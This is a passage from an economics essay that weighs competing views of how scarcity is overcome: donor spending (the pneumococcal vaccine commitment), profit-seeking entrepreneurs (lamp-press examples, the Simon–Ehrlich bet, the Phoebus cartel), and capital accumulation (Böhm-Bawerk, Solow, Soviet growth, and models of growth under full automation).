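Real companies behave much like this. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, describe how vaccine makers were long reluctant to invest in new vaccines for the developing world, where they had little prospect of a good return. According to Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, complex vaccines such as the pneumococcal one normally reach those countries 10 to 15 years late.

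Donors tried to fix this by adding money to the need. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy a vaccine against it, through an arrangement called an advance market commitment. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). A firm that promised a given share of the 200 million doses needed each year got the same share of the fund, as a top-up on its early sales. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year and so qualified for 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on about the first fifth of their doses. Donors tied the money to capacity because a firm with no rivals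 could otherwise have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

By 2016, manufacturers were supplying over 160 million doses a year, enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. They admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. They make a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine.

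Critics think the donors overpaid. The MSF Access Campaign (2020) argued that the donors knew too little about production costs and that a lower price would still have attracted the manufacturers. Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, but argue that offering too little would have been worse, because children would have gone without the vaccine.

Money increased supply here, but it mostly paid for factories. One version of the vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and versions suited to poor countries were in late trials. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new products, and there were serious shortages for the first three or four years. Covid-19 vaccines are a similar case. The US government ordered $29.2 billion worth, many of them before approval, which probably did speed up the companies'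 work. But Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) point out in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* that the companies could move fast because public money had supported the basic science for decades.

Say's reasoning also applies to the donors. He imagined a priest who buys a gown with money from taxes, and argued that the priest takes the place of the taxpayer, who would have bought something else. The $1.5 billion likewise came out of what people in richer countries had produced. It was an excellent use of the money, but it transferred existing purchasing power to children who had none rather than creating more.

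### When extra spending raises output

Say's argument about the priest assumes that a new purchase must displace an old one, but whether it does depends on how busy the economy is. In a simplified case, Keynes supposed that extra spending creates jobs without raising prices while anyone is unemployed, and raises only prices once everyone has work. He called the second condition "true inflation". The lumber mills described earlier were in that position, since extra demand raised the price of boards but not the number produced.

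Economists have tried to measure the difference with the government spending multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of public spending. Fazzari, Morley and Panovska (2015), in *State-dependent effects of fiscal policy*, estimate it at 1.6 when the US economy has a lot of spare capacity and find it smaller at other times. Ramey and Zubairy find no evidence that it is higher when unemployment is high, and most of their estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.8. A multiplier below one means output rises by less than the government spends, so public spending must have displaced some private spending. The evidence for Keynes's sharp contrast is therefore mixed.

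One reason may be that workers are sometimes idle even when there are enough customers. Ghassibe and Zanetti (2022) show in a theoretical model that public spending works well in a recession that began with a fall in demand, but has little effect or even does harm in one that began with a fall in supply.

Menger gave an example of the second kind. In 1862 the American Civil War cut Europe off from its main source of cotton, and thousands of English mill workers lost their jobs. The mills were intact, the workers were willing and people still wanted shirts, but no amount of spending could have produced the cloth without cotton. The high price of cotton gave farmers in Egypt and India a reason to plant more of it. Desire backed by money can influence what producers make and reward them for making it, but the farmers still needed land, seed, water and a season to grow the crop.

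## The view that profit-seeking entrepreneurs overcome scarcity

The farmers in Egypt and India planted more cotton without being ordered to, because they could keep the difference between what the English mills were paying and what the crop cost to grow. Some economists think most progress against scarcity happens this way. In their view, wants are plentiful and useful knowledge often goes unused, so goods stay scarce until somebody risks resources on using that knowledge to meet those wants.

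### How profit lowers a price

The earlier worked example included a new machine that cut the cost of a good, but didn't explain why anyone would install it. Here the good is lamps and the demand curve is the same, with quantities in thousands of lamps a year and prices in dollars. Existing workshops make lamps for $4 each, including the cost of the owners' time and capital. Competition keeps the price at $4, so buyers purchase 60,000 lamps a year and the workshops make no economic profit.

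Anyone can see that lamps sell for $4, but one entrepreneur works out that a stamping press could make them for $2 each. She spends $100,000 getting the press to work, then offers lamps at $3.90 and wins the whole market. Her margin attracts a rival, who builds a similar press in the second year, and competition between them lowers the price to $3. By the third year, several firms have presses and the price has fallen to $2.

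| Year | Price | Lamps sold | Entrepreneur's earnings above running costs | Buyers' gain over the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $4 | 60,000 | – | – |
| 1 | $3.90 | 61,000 | $115,900 | $6,050 |
| 2 | $3 | 70,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| 3 onwards | $2 | 80,000 | 0 | $140,000 a year |

She recovers her $100,000 and has $50,900 left over. Over twenty years the buyers gain about $2.6 million, and her earnings are about 5 per cent of everyone's combined gains. The old workshops have to buy presses or close, and some of their owners and workers are worse off.

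The result depends on how fast rivals copy her press. If they could copy it on the first day, the price would drop to $2 and she would lose her $100,000, so she would never start. If they could never copy it, buyers would go on paying $3.90.

The price also stops falling at $2, because nobody can profit by selling a lamp for less than it costs to make. It falls further only when someone finds a cheaper method. Entrepreneurs can repeat this many times, and the price may become very low, but nobody seeking profit has a reason to give lamps away.

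### Noticing errors and upsetting markets

Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, and Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian who ended his career at Harvard, each built a theory around one part of this process. *The concept of entrepreneur of Schumpeter in comparison to Kirzner* (Vaz-Curado and Mueller, 2019) compares the two theories. Kirzner's entrepreneur notices other people's mistakes, such as selling something for less than buyers elsewhere would pay. She buys at the low price and sells at the high one, which brings the two prices together. Kirzner called the talent for spotting such mistakes "alertness".

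Fish markets in Kerala, in southern India, show how much such gaps can matter. In the 1990s, fishermen who landed sardines at a crowded beach often found no buyers, while people a few miles along the coast couldn't get enough fish. The fishermen threw away 5 to 8 per cent of the catch. The economist Robert Jensen found that once fishermen could call ahead from their boats by mobile phone, prices along the coast converged and the waste stopped. Fishermen earned more and buyers paid slightly less.

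Schumpeter's 1911 theory starts with an economy in which every firm repeats last year's work, covers its costs and makes no profit. An entrepreneur then introduces a new product or method that makes other firms' plans obsolete, a process Schumpeter later named "creative destruction". In 1956, for example, the American haulier Malcom McLean loaded 58 containers onto a converted tanker. His company put the loading cost at about 16 cents a ton, against $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship. Within a few decades, containers had made much of world trade cheaper and emptied the old docks of Manhattan and London.

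The lamp example contains both kinds of entrepreneur. The woman with the press is Schumpeter's kind, and the rivals who notice that a $3.90 lamp costs $2 to make are Kirzner's kind. Schumpeter's kind matters more for post-scarcity because large, repeated falls in cost require new methods. Alert traders can bring an economy closer to the best use of what it already has, but once the Kerala fishermen had stopped throwing sardines away, better trading could not save any more.

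Later economists in Kirzner's tradition put more weight on risk. *Austrian Economics and Entrepreneurship* (McCaffrey, Bylund and Klein, 2024) describes a "Judgment-Based Approach", in which entrepreneurs commit resources before anyone can know whether their plan will work. This seems closer to the truth, since noticing an opportunity puts no money at risk, but the lamp-maker would have lost her $100,000 if the press had jammed. About half of new American businesses close within five years, so a fair account of what entrepreneurs earn has to include those who lose money.

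### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, tried in 2004 to estimate what innovators earn across the American economy. He reasoned that if they kept much of the gain from new methods, profits would rise whenever productivity grew quickly, and prices would fall by less than costs did. Using figures for non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators at first capture about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation. He judged that this share then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as others copy them. A simplified version of the calculation, for a gain that lasts indefinitely, is:

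$$\text{innovators' share} = 0.07 \times \frac{r}{r + 0.20}$$

Here r is the rate at which people discount future gains, after allowing for growth. If r is 9 per cent, the share is about 2.2 per cent, which is Nordhaus's own figure. The share cannot exceed 7 per cent, whatever the value of r. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the gains. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich only until others learned how, because gold would then cost little more than lead.

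If Nordhaus is roughly right, buyers get nearly all the benefit of innovation, and the profits that critics resent are a small price for it. But his method doesn't show that the hope of profit caused the innovations. Some of the productivity growth he measured came from university research, government laboratories and improvements by ordinary employees, and including that growth makes innovators' share of the gains look smaller. His data also end in 2001, before the largest technology companies reached their present size.

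A low share also weakens the incentive to innovate. An innovator who expects to keep $2 of every $100 of benefit will turn down a project that costs $3 and would bring other people $98. So the figure that best shows how widely the gains spread is also a reason to think that profit-seekers innovate too little.

### The bet on five metals

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which warned that a growing population would run short of resources. The economist Julian Simon believed the opposite. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, he expected people to respond to a price rise by consuming less, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. He thought these responses together would push the price below where it had started.

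Simon publicly offered to bet that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive. Desrochers and Geloso (2016), in *Snatching the Wrong Conclusions from the Jaws of Defeat*, quote Ehrlich's reply that he and two colleagues would accept before "other greedy people" did. Ehrlich's group chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten at September 1980 prices. If the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 basket rose by September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him.

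Simon won the bet, even though the world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years. Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990 because the real price of the basket had fallen by 36 per cent. The metals still cost around $1,000 in total, while American consumer prices had risen by about 58 per cent.

Tin fell furthest, by 72 per cent, and it arguably should not have been in the basket. For decades an international council of governments had propped up tin's price by limiting exports and buying surplus metal. The high price encouraged new mines in Brazil and gave drinks companies another reason to use aluminium cans. In October 1985 the council ran out of money, and the price roughly halved. Simon had predicted new supplies and substitutes like these, but the size of the fall owed a lot to how high governments had held the price in 1980.

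*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) calculates who would have won the Simon–Ehrlich bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. The real bet fell in one of his fifteen worst periods, and 1998 to 2008 would have been his best. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 25-year bets. Because the ten-year periods overlap, the 99 results provide only about ten decades of independent evidence, but they are enough to show that Simon's victory proved very little. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as a financial trade and concludes that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully chosen basket.

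HumanProgress, a website that shares Simon's outlook, replies that metal prices should be compared with wages. If the basket's price is measured by how long a blue-collar worker had to work to buy it, Simon wins 54.2 per cent of the ten-year bets up to 2019. The site raises this to 69.9 per cent by leaving out wars, which is less convincing because military demand does make metals scarcer.

According to HumanProgress, the basket of metals cost about 30 times as much in dollars in 2019 as in 1900, while hourly pay was about 236 times as high, so an hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal. But consumer prices also rose about thirtyfold, so metals became no cheaper relative to other goods. Workers could afford more metal because they had become more productive at almost everything.

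That is still remarkable, because the world's mines produced about forty times as much copper in 2019 as in 1900. If the Earth's stock of metal had been the main limit, such a large increase should have made copper far more expensive. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices measure only how scarce one resource is relative to others, not absolute scarcity. He is right that prices don't show how much copper is left in the ground, but relative scarcity is the kind that affects how well people live.

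### Resources that people make

Bradley (2007) argues in *Resourceship* that people make mineral resources in much the same way as they make manufactured goods, which would explain how output could grow so much on a finite planet. He takes the idea from the economist Erich Zimmermann, who wrote in 1951 that "resources are not, they become." Crude oil, for example, was useless until people knew how to refine it and had engines to burn it.

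Copper is a good example. In the early 1900s the engineer Daniel Jackling proposed to mine a mountain at Bingham Canyon, Utah, whose rock was only about 2 per cent copper. Many people in the industry thought the ore too poor to mine. Jackling's company made it profitable by digging on a large scale with steam shovels, and the mountain became one of the most productive copper mines in history. Many mines now work ore with less than 1 per cent copper.

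Bradley also points to the poor record of people who treated minerals as a fixed stock. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that coal would become ruinously expensive in Britain within a century, and perhaps within a lifetime. He assumed that demand would keep growing by 3.5 per cent a year, but growth had slowed to less than 1 per cent by the early twentieth century, and the real price of coal hardly changed. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling proved that if a mineral's total stock is fixed and known, its price minus the cost of extraction should rise at the rate of interest. Bradley cites a 1998 survey of later research, which found that real mineral prices mostly had not followed this pattern.

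He attributes the failure to the way firms look for minerals. They pay to prove that a deposit exists only when they expect to use it fairly soon, so known reserves resemble the stock in a warehouse. In the first decades of the car and the aeroplane, known oil reserves would have lasted only about ten years at the rate people were using them.

Bradley goes too far when he concludes from this that minerals have no limit that matters to economics. He argues that since nobody can know the total supply, a mineral is in effect as reproducible as a factory product. But a limit can exist even if nobody knows where it is. Poorer ore also takes more rock, energy and water for each ton of metal, and better methods have to more than offset these increases every time. Even if he is right, factory products are scarce too, so his theory gives a reason to expect copper to be cheap, but not free.

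Copper supply is again a test of the theory. Els (2026), in *Acid test*, reports a July warning from the International Energy Agency that the supply outlook has "worsened considerably", partly because war in the Middle East and a Chinese export ban have disrupted supplies of the sulphuric acid that many producers use to extract the metal. Jamasmie (2026), in *The copper the world needs is already above ground*, presents a proposal to recover copper from the waste heaps of old mines, the kind of response Simon would have expected. Such projects take years to build, and it is still uncertain whether they will close the supply gap.

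### Is abundance the enemy of profit?

The Zeitgeist Movement rejects the idea that people who profit from scarcity will end it. P2P Foundation's *Resource-Based Economy* quotes the movement as saying that "Abundance, Efficiency and Sustainability are, very simply, the enemies of profit." The movement argues in its *FAQs* that firms gain when a resource runs low, because they earn more on each unit, and that cost-cutting makes every product "immediately inferior by design". Critics of markets also point to patents and to farmers who destroyed food to keep its price up.

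The conflict of interest here is between what is good for one seller and what is good for all sellers together. Suppose ten firms now own lamp presses, and each lamp costs $2 to make. If the ten act as one, they earn the most by making 40,000 lamps a year and charging $6 each.

| What the ten firms do | Lamps sold | Price | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes 4,000 | 40,000 | $6 | $16,000 each |
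| One makes 8,000, the rest 4,000 | 44,000 | $5.60 | $28,800 for the one, $14,400 for each of the rest |
| Each makes 8,000 | 80,000 | $2 | 0 |

The firms as a group profit from scarcity, as the movement claims. But each firm can nearly double its own profit by expanding output while the others don't, and when they all expand, buyers get twice as many lamps at a third of the price. An outsider with her own press has even less reason to limit output. Sellers who want to keep a good scarce therefore have to stop one another from expanding and keep newcomers out, which is difficult without help from the law.

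The destroyed crops fit this pattern. In 1933, when many Americans were hungry, farmers ploughed under about 10 million acres of cotton, and the government bought and slaughtered some six million young pigs. No single farmer would have gained by destroying his own crop, because one farm is too small to affect the price. The farmers destroyed their crops because the government paid them to. Bradley mentions a similar case, in which American rules meant to conserve oil became a way to keep its price up for producers.

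The movement has a stronger case on planned obsolescence. The best evidence is the Phoebus cartel, which the leading makers of light bulbs, including Osram, Philips and affiliates of General Electric, formed in December 1924. They divided the world into territories and agreed that household bulbs should last 1,000 hours, although many at the time lasted 1,500 or more. They tested one another's bulbs and fined members whose bulbs lasted too long.

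The firms had a technical defence. A longer-lasting filament gives less light for the same electricity, and a British government inquiry accepted in 1951 that 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise. But the fines suggest that some members could have gained by selling longer-lasting bulbs. In 1931 the Scandinavian company Luma began selling bulbs for considerably less than the cartel did. Luma's entry hurt the cartel, as the theory predicts, although Luma belonged to consumer co-operatives and did not aim to enrich its owners.

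Without a cartel, a firm that makes things too flimsy risks losing customers to a rival whose products last. This competition works when buyers can judge how long a product will last, as they largely can with cars. The average car on American roads is now over twelve years old, more than twice the average in 1970, though high prices for new cars are part of the reason. Competition works badly for products like printers and phones, because buyers learn about a weak battery or an end to software updates only after they have paid.

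The Zeitgeist Movement's book makes a weaker argument, that markets treat anything that reduces the need for labour or the turnover of goods as inefficient. But markets reward firms for using less labour. The lamp entrepreneur made money because her press used less labour and material, and the movement complains elsewhere that firms are always replacing workers with machines.

Patents are the hardest case for defenders of profit, because they deliberately restrict competition, as a cartel does. If a patent had let the lamp entrepreneur keep rivals out for twenty years, she would have gone on charging $3.90 and earning $115,900 a year. Buyers would have gained $6,050 a year instead of $140,000, and would have gone without 19,000 lamps a year that they valued at more than the $2 cost. Since her two-year lead was enough to repay her, the patent would have been a pure loss to everyone else. But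 if the press had cost $1 million to develop, she would not have built it without a patent. Patents are easiest to defend for products such as new drugs, which are expensive to develop and cheap to copy.

The movement's argument is therefore right about sellers who can act together or exclude rivals, but wrong about profit in general. It is strongest for digital goods such as software, where, as Bastani pointed out, firms rely on copyright or monopoly to recover their costs.

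### What the search for profit needs

Property law partly determines whether the search for profit makes goods plentiful. Desrochers and Geloso stress that Simon's prediction assumed secure property rights and freely set prices. The lamp entrepreneur would not have spent $100,000 if someone could have taken the press. Where nobody owns a resource, the same motive can make it scarcer. Trawler owners off Newfoundland bought bigger ships and better sonar, and each had good reason to catch the cod before somebody else did. By 1992 so few cod were left that the Canadian government closed the fishery.

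The law also affects which kinds of enterprise are profitable. A clever person may earn more by lobbying for a tariff than by building a better press. The economist William Baumol argued in 1990 that societies differ less in how many entrepreneurs they have than in what they reward entrepreneurs for doing.

Entrepreneurs also need prices. The woman with the press could compare $2 with $4 only because steel, glass, labour and lamps all had prices in the same unit. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist who taught Kirzner, argued that nobody could make such comparisons without markets. His argument applies directly to Fresco's plan.

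Finally, she needed $100,000 before she had sold any lamps. She might have saved it or borrowed it from someone who had. Either way, the engineers who built the press had to eat while they worked, and other people had to grow their food.

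## The view that capital goods are what overcome scarcity

Some economists think that people overcome scarcity in general the way they got the lamp press, by supporting toolmakers until the tool is ready. People consume less than they could now, use the freed time to build tools, and then produce far more with them. On this view, a want or a business idea adds to the supply of goods only when it leads somebody to save and build tools.

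### Taking the long way round

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk gave the classic statement of this view in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889). He describes a peasant who lives some distance from a spring. The peasant can walk there whenever he is thirsty and drink from his hands. He can also fell a tree, hollow out a pail and carry home a day's supply. Or he can hollow out many trunks, lay them end to end and bring running water to his door. Each method takes longer to set up than the one before and gives him more water for less daily effort. Some goods can only be made indirectly. Nobody can make spectacles from sand and iron ore with bare hands, for example.

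Böhm-Bawerk called such methods "roundabout". He thought they work because they let people use natural forces that are stronger or finer than human hands. A quarryman cannot tear a rock face apart, but he can drill a hole and fill it with gunpowder. Böhm-Bawerk insisted that people know this from experience and that economic theory could not prove it. Not every roundabout method is worth the time it takes. A peasant who spent a year carving a beautiful pail would get very little water for the effort.

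In an 1896 reply to his critics, Böhm-Bawerk quoted an objection from one of them, White, that modern industry mostly shortens production. White's example was drilling for oil instead of sending ships to the Arctic for whales. The example is not clear-cut, because an oil industry needs steelworks, drilling rigs and refineries before it can sell any lamp fuel. But White was right that a discovery can make production both quicker and more plentiful, so the length of the production process cannot fully explain why output increases.

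### The castaway's net

Roundabout methods also require saving. Suppose a castaway catches 4 fish a day by hand and needs 3 to live on. If he eats 3 and dries 1 each day, after 15 days he will have 15 dried fish, enough to live on for 5 days while he makes a net. If he eats all 4, he will keep catching 4 a day for as long as he stays on the island.

The net catches 12 fish a day and lasts 60 days. Over the 65 days he spends making and using it, he lands 720 fish, compared with the 260 he would have caught by hand. To replace the net, he has to put aside 15 of the 720 fish to live on while he makes another. If he eats those and has no other food when the net falls apart, he must go back to fishing by hand, with nothing saved.

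The dried fish gave the castaway five days in which he did not have to fish. Böhm-Bawerk stressed that people building capital are really saving this time, rather than the fish themselves. He also noted that someone who needs the whole working day to stay alive cannot begin to build capital. If the castaway caught only 3 fish a day, he could not get a net by saving.

The German economist Karl Rodbertus concluded from such cases that productive work, not saving, creates capital. Böhm-Bawerk replied that both are indispensable, because a man who catches a fourth fish but eats it never gets a net. He conceded that saving need not be painful. Someone with an income of £100,000 who spends only half of it makes no great sacrifice, so the need for saving does not by itself justify the income that owners draw from capital.

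The saver and the builder can be different people. In Böhm-Bawerk's fishing example, a man who catches 3 fish a day borrows 90 fish and lives on them for a month while he makes a boat and a net. He then catches 30 a day and ends the year with 10,050 fish instead of 1,095. He could repay the loan many times over, but he could get it only if someone else had already saved 90 fish.

A whole country faces the same problem. Böhm-Bawerk imagines a nation with ten million workers and a stock of equipment and half-finished goods that embodies thirty million years of past labour. Each year, stock worth six million labour-years turns into consumer goods. To keep the stock intact, six million workers must spend the year replenishing it, which leaves only four million to work directly on goods for immediate use. If all ten million switched to immediate use, people would live very well for a year, but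 their stores of materials and equipment would then be badly depleted.

Vienneau (2025), in *A Robinsade For Austrian Capital Theory*, objects that the island story breaks down in a modern economy. In the fuller version of the story, people who save more push down the interest rate, and cheaper loans lead firms to choose more roundabout methods. A well-known example that Paul Samuelson published in 1966 shows what can go wrong. One way to make a drink takes 7 units of labour two years before the sale. Another takes 2 units three years before the sale and 6 units one year before it. The cost of each, with interest at rate r on the wages, is:

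$$7(1+r)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2(1+r)^3 + 6(1+r)$$

With no interest, the 7-unit method is cheaper. At 75 per cent interest the other method is cheaper, and at 150 per cent the 7-unit method is cheaper again. So a fall in the interest rate does not reliably push firms towards one kind of method, and nobody can say which of these two uses more capital without knowing the interest rate. Vienneau cites another example, from 1980, with three such switches.

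This is a serious problem for the theory of interest and for anyone who treats capital as a single quantity. It weakens the claim that tools raise output much less. The net still catches 12 fish a day, and its maker still needs food while making it.

### Why more of the same stops working

If one net is so useful, the castaway might seem to need only more saving and more nets. But he has one pair of hands, so a second net would mostly lie on the beach. He could put more work into each net instead:

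| Days spent making each net | Fish a day while it lasts (60 days) | Average catch a day, including time spent making it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 16 | 13.7 |
| 20 | 18 | 13.5 |

The first five days of work nearly triple his catch. The next five add much less, and ten more leave him slightly worse off. Böhm-Bawerk expected the same pattern everywhere. In an example with invented figures, a worker produces £15 a year without capital, £35 with a one-year production process, £45 with a two-year process and only £70 with a ten-year process.

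Economists often describe a whole economy with a formula in which K is capital, L is labour and Y is output:

$$Y = K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital and labour in rich countries. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by the cube root of 2, an increase of only about 26 per cent. Doubling output without adding labour takes eight times as much capital.

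Wear makes matters worse, because a bigger stock of machines needs more replacements. Suppose a country invests a quarter of its output, 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, and its capital is worth two and a half years' output. Half of its investment replaces worn-out machines and the other half adds new ones. As capital grows faster than output, replacements take up a growing share of investment. When capital reaches five years' output, replacements take up all of the investment and growth stops. Output is then only 41 per cent higher than at the start, and it will not rise further unless the country saves more, finds more workers or learns better methods.

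### Solow's division of American growth

Rich countries have grown by far more than 41 per cent, so something besides accumulation must have contributed. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), the American economist Robert Solow tried to measure that contribution in the US private non-farm economy from 1909 to 1949. He used capital's share of income to estimate how much extra output each year's extra capital should have produced. He attributed the rest of the growth to "technical change", by which he meant anything that let the same labour and capital produce more.

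Between 1909 and 1949, output per hour of work rose from 62 cents to $1.275 in constant prices, while capital per hour rose by about 30 per cent. Solow calculated that an hour's work with the capital of 1949 but the methods of 1909 would have produced only about 70 cents. Extra capital therefore accounted for about 8 cents of the 65-cent rise, or one-eighth, and better technique for the other seven-eighths.

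Solow's result does not quite refute the view that capital goods overcome scarcity, because his seven-eighths is a remainder that contains everything he did not measure, including better schooling. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued that measuring inputs more carefully removes most of such a remainder, though they later retreated from their lowest estimates of it. New techniques also often require new machines. A railway, for example, has to buy new locomotives to benefit from the diesel engine. Solow himself built a model along these lines a few years after his original result.

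His calculation counts against a narrower claim, that a country can become rich by accumulating more of the equipment it already has. Americans were twice as productive in 1949 as in 1909, but not because they had twice as many 1909 machines.

### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union came close to testing the view that capital goods are what overcome scarcity. Its planners could hold down consumption and build factories on a scale that few elected governments would have dared. The share of output that went into investment more than doubled between 1950 and 1987, according to a review of the research in Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, but growth still slowed.

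Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for how much each country invested in capital and education. They also found that each extra unit of capital added less and less to Soviet output, while general efficiency kept improving at a steady rate.

Japan and South Korea also relied on rapid accumulation, with much better results. Easterly and Fischer traced the difference to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the formula above, the elasticity between capital and labour is 1. In 1970 Martin Weitzman had estimated about 0.4 for Soviet industry, which means that machines were poor replacements for workers. If capital again starts with a third of income and k is the amount of capital relative to the start, output with an elasticity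 of 0.4 is:

$$Y = 100\left(\tfrac{1}{3}k^{-1.5} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{-2/3}$$

| Capital, with the same workers | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 126 | 118 |
| 4 times | 159 | 126 |
| 8 times | 200 | 129 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 131 |

With the lower elasticity, multiplying capital by a thousand raises output by less than a third, because there are no additional workers to run the new machines.

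Other economists doubt this explanation. According to Simon, Brendan Beare argued in 2008 that Soviet data are too poor to estimate the elasticity at all, and that they suggest technical progress slowed instead. Popov, in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, agrees that progress slowed. He estimates that yearly growth in efficiency rose from 0.6 per cent in the 1930s to 2.8 per cent in the 1950s, then fell each decade until it turned negative in the 1980s. Beare's doubts about the data seem justified, so the figure of 0.4 is uncertain. But on either account, growth slowed even though Soviet planners more than doubled the investment rate.

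### The right machines

Part of the Soviet trouble was that planners favoured building new plants over replacing old equipment. Many factories kept obsolete machines running for decades, which tied up mechanics and machine tools in repairs. National accounts can record a new lathe and a forty-year-old one as similar amounts of capital, although the new one does far more work.

Capital goods also depend on one another. A castaway with a net gains more from a canoe than from another net, and a lorry is worth little without a road. Böhm-Bawerk made a similar point about timing, using an imaginary nation with six million people at work on capital. If the nation put them all on goods due for completion within a year, it would invest as much labour as before, but its longer projects would stop half-built and output would fall the following year. The total amount invested does not show such mistakes.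 Avoiding them requires some way of comparing one capital good with another, and this need is a large part of the argument about prices.

### What changes if machines replace workers

In all these examples, capital has diminishing returns because the number of workers stays the same. Full automation means that machines can do every task in production, including making and repairing machines, so it would remove that limit. The castaway's second net would no longer go unused, because the castaway could also build a machine to cast it.

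If nothing else is in short supply, doubling the machines then doubles output. Call the output from each unit of capital A, the share of output saved and invested s, and the share of capital that wears out each year d. Output is A times K, investment adds sAK to the stock and wear removes dK, so the yearly growth rate is:

$$g = sA - d$$

No term in this formula shrinks as capital accumulates. With wear of 5 per cent a year, it gives these results:

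| Share of output saved | Output per unit of capital | Growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | 5% | 14 years |
| 25% | 1 | 20% | 4 years |
| 50% | 1 | 45% | 2 years |
| 10% | 0.4 | –1% | Never |

The country in the top row has the same saving, wear and starting capital as the one whose output stopped growing after rising 41 per cent. With full automation, its output doubles every 14 years for as long as the assumptions hold, even without new inventions.

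The last row shows that automation does not guarantee abundance. An automated economy that consumes nine-tenths of its output wears out its machines faster than it replaces them. Somebody still has to save, but saving soon makes higher consumption possible. If A is 1, a country that saves half its output initially consumes a third less than one that saves a quarter, but overtakes it in just over two years.

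The formula leaves out land and any other input that machines cannot multiply, and it requires machines to replace people everywhere. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case for growth about ten times faster than today's and nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They judged such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but did not think high confidence was warranted. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but mostly at work done on computers. The formula also requires machines that can mine, build and repair.

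### How much of a supply chain is automated

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that in one sense nothing has yet been completely automated. A factory with hardly any workers can look fully automated, but it still depends on people to mine the ore, drive the lorries and build its machines.

Trammell looks at what Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* calls the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the share of spending on a good that goes to capital instead of labour, counting every supplier in the chain. Suppose an appliance sells for $100. The final factory adds $40 of value, of which $36 goes to the owners of its machines and $4 to its workers, so it looks 90 per cent automated. It spends the other $60 on parts, and the parts makers and their suppliers split that evenly between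 capital and labour. Capital therefore receives $66 of the $100. If the factory replaced its last workers, capital's share would rise only to 70 per cent.

Trammell puts the share at around 50 per cent for computers and electronic products made in the United States, and says it has been very stable. That is striking given how much cheaper and better these products have become. He expects a real change when the share for some goods reaches 100 per cent, because machines could then make more of those goods, and more of the machines that produce them, without human work.

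The weak spot may be the making of capital goods. *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure* (Samuels and Senel, 2026) traces American spending back through domestic suppliers to the workers and capital behind it. Workers without a college degree contributed a larger share of the value of investment goods, such as buildings and equipment, than of any other category of spending. An automated economy would most need to reproduce these goods, and much of the work of making them takes place on building sites and factory floors.

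The statistic can also mislead. Samuels and Senel's accounts assume that there is no pure profit, so whatever a firm earns from market power counts as payment for capital. A company that raised its prices would therefore look more automated even if it had bought no robots. The method also cannot measure how much labour went into imported parts.

### Machines that make machines

Several researchers have recently tried to estimate how fast an economy could grow once those chains close. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace the workers in every industry, then calculates how quickly all the industries together could produce a second copy of themselves. This is the sA – d calculation with hundreds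 of kinds of capital instead of one. With American production methods from 2017 and no new inventions beyond the automation itself, he finds that output could double about once a year.

His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows what slows this down. The figures below are for factories that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Time to double |
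|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing equipment | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

Under full automation, people still face the castaway's choice between eating a fish and drying it, and how much they consume becomes the main influence on how fast the economy grows.

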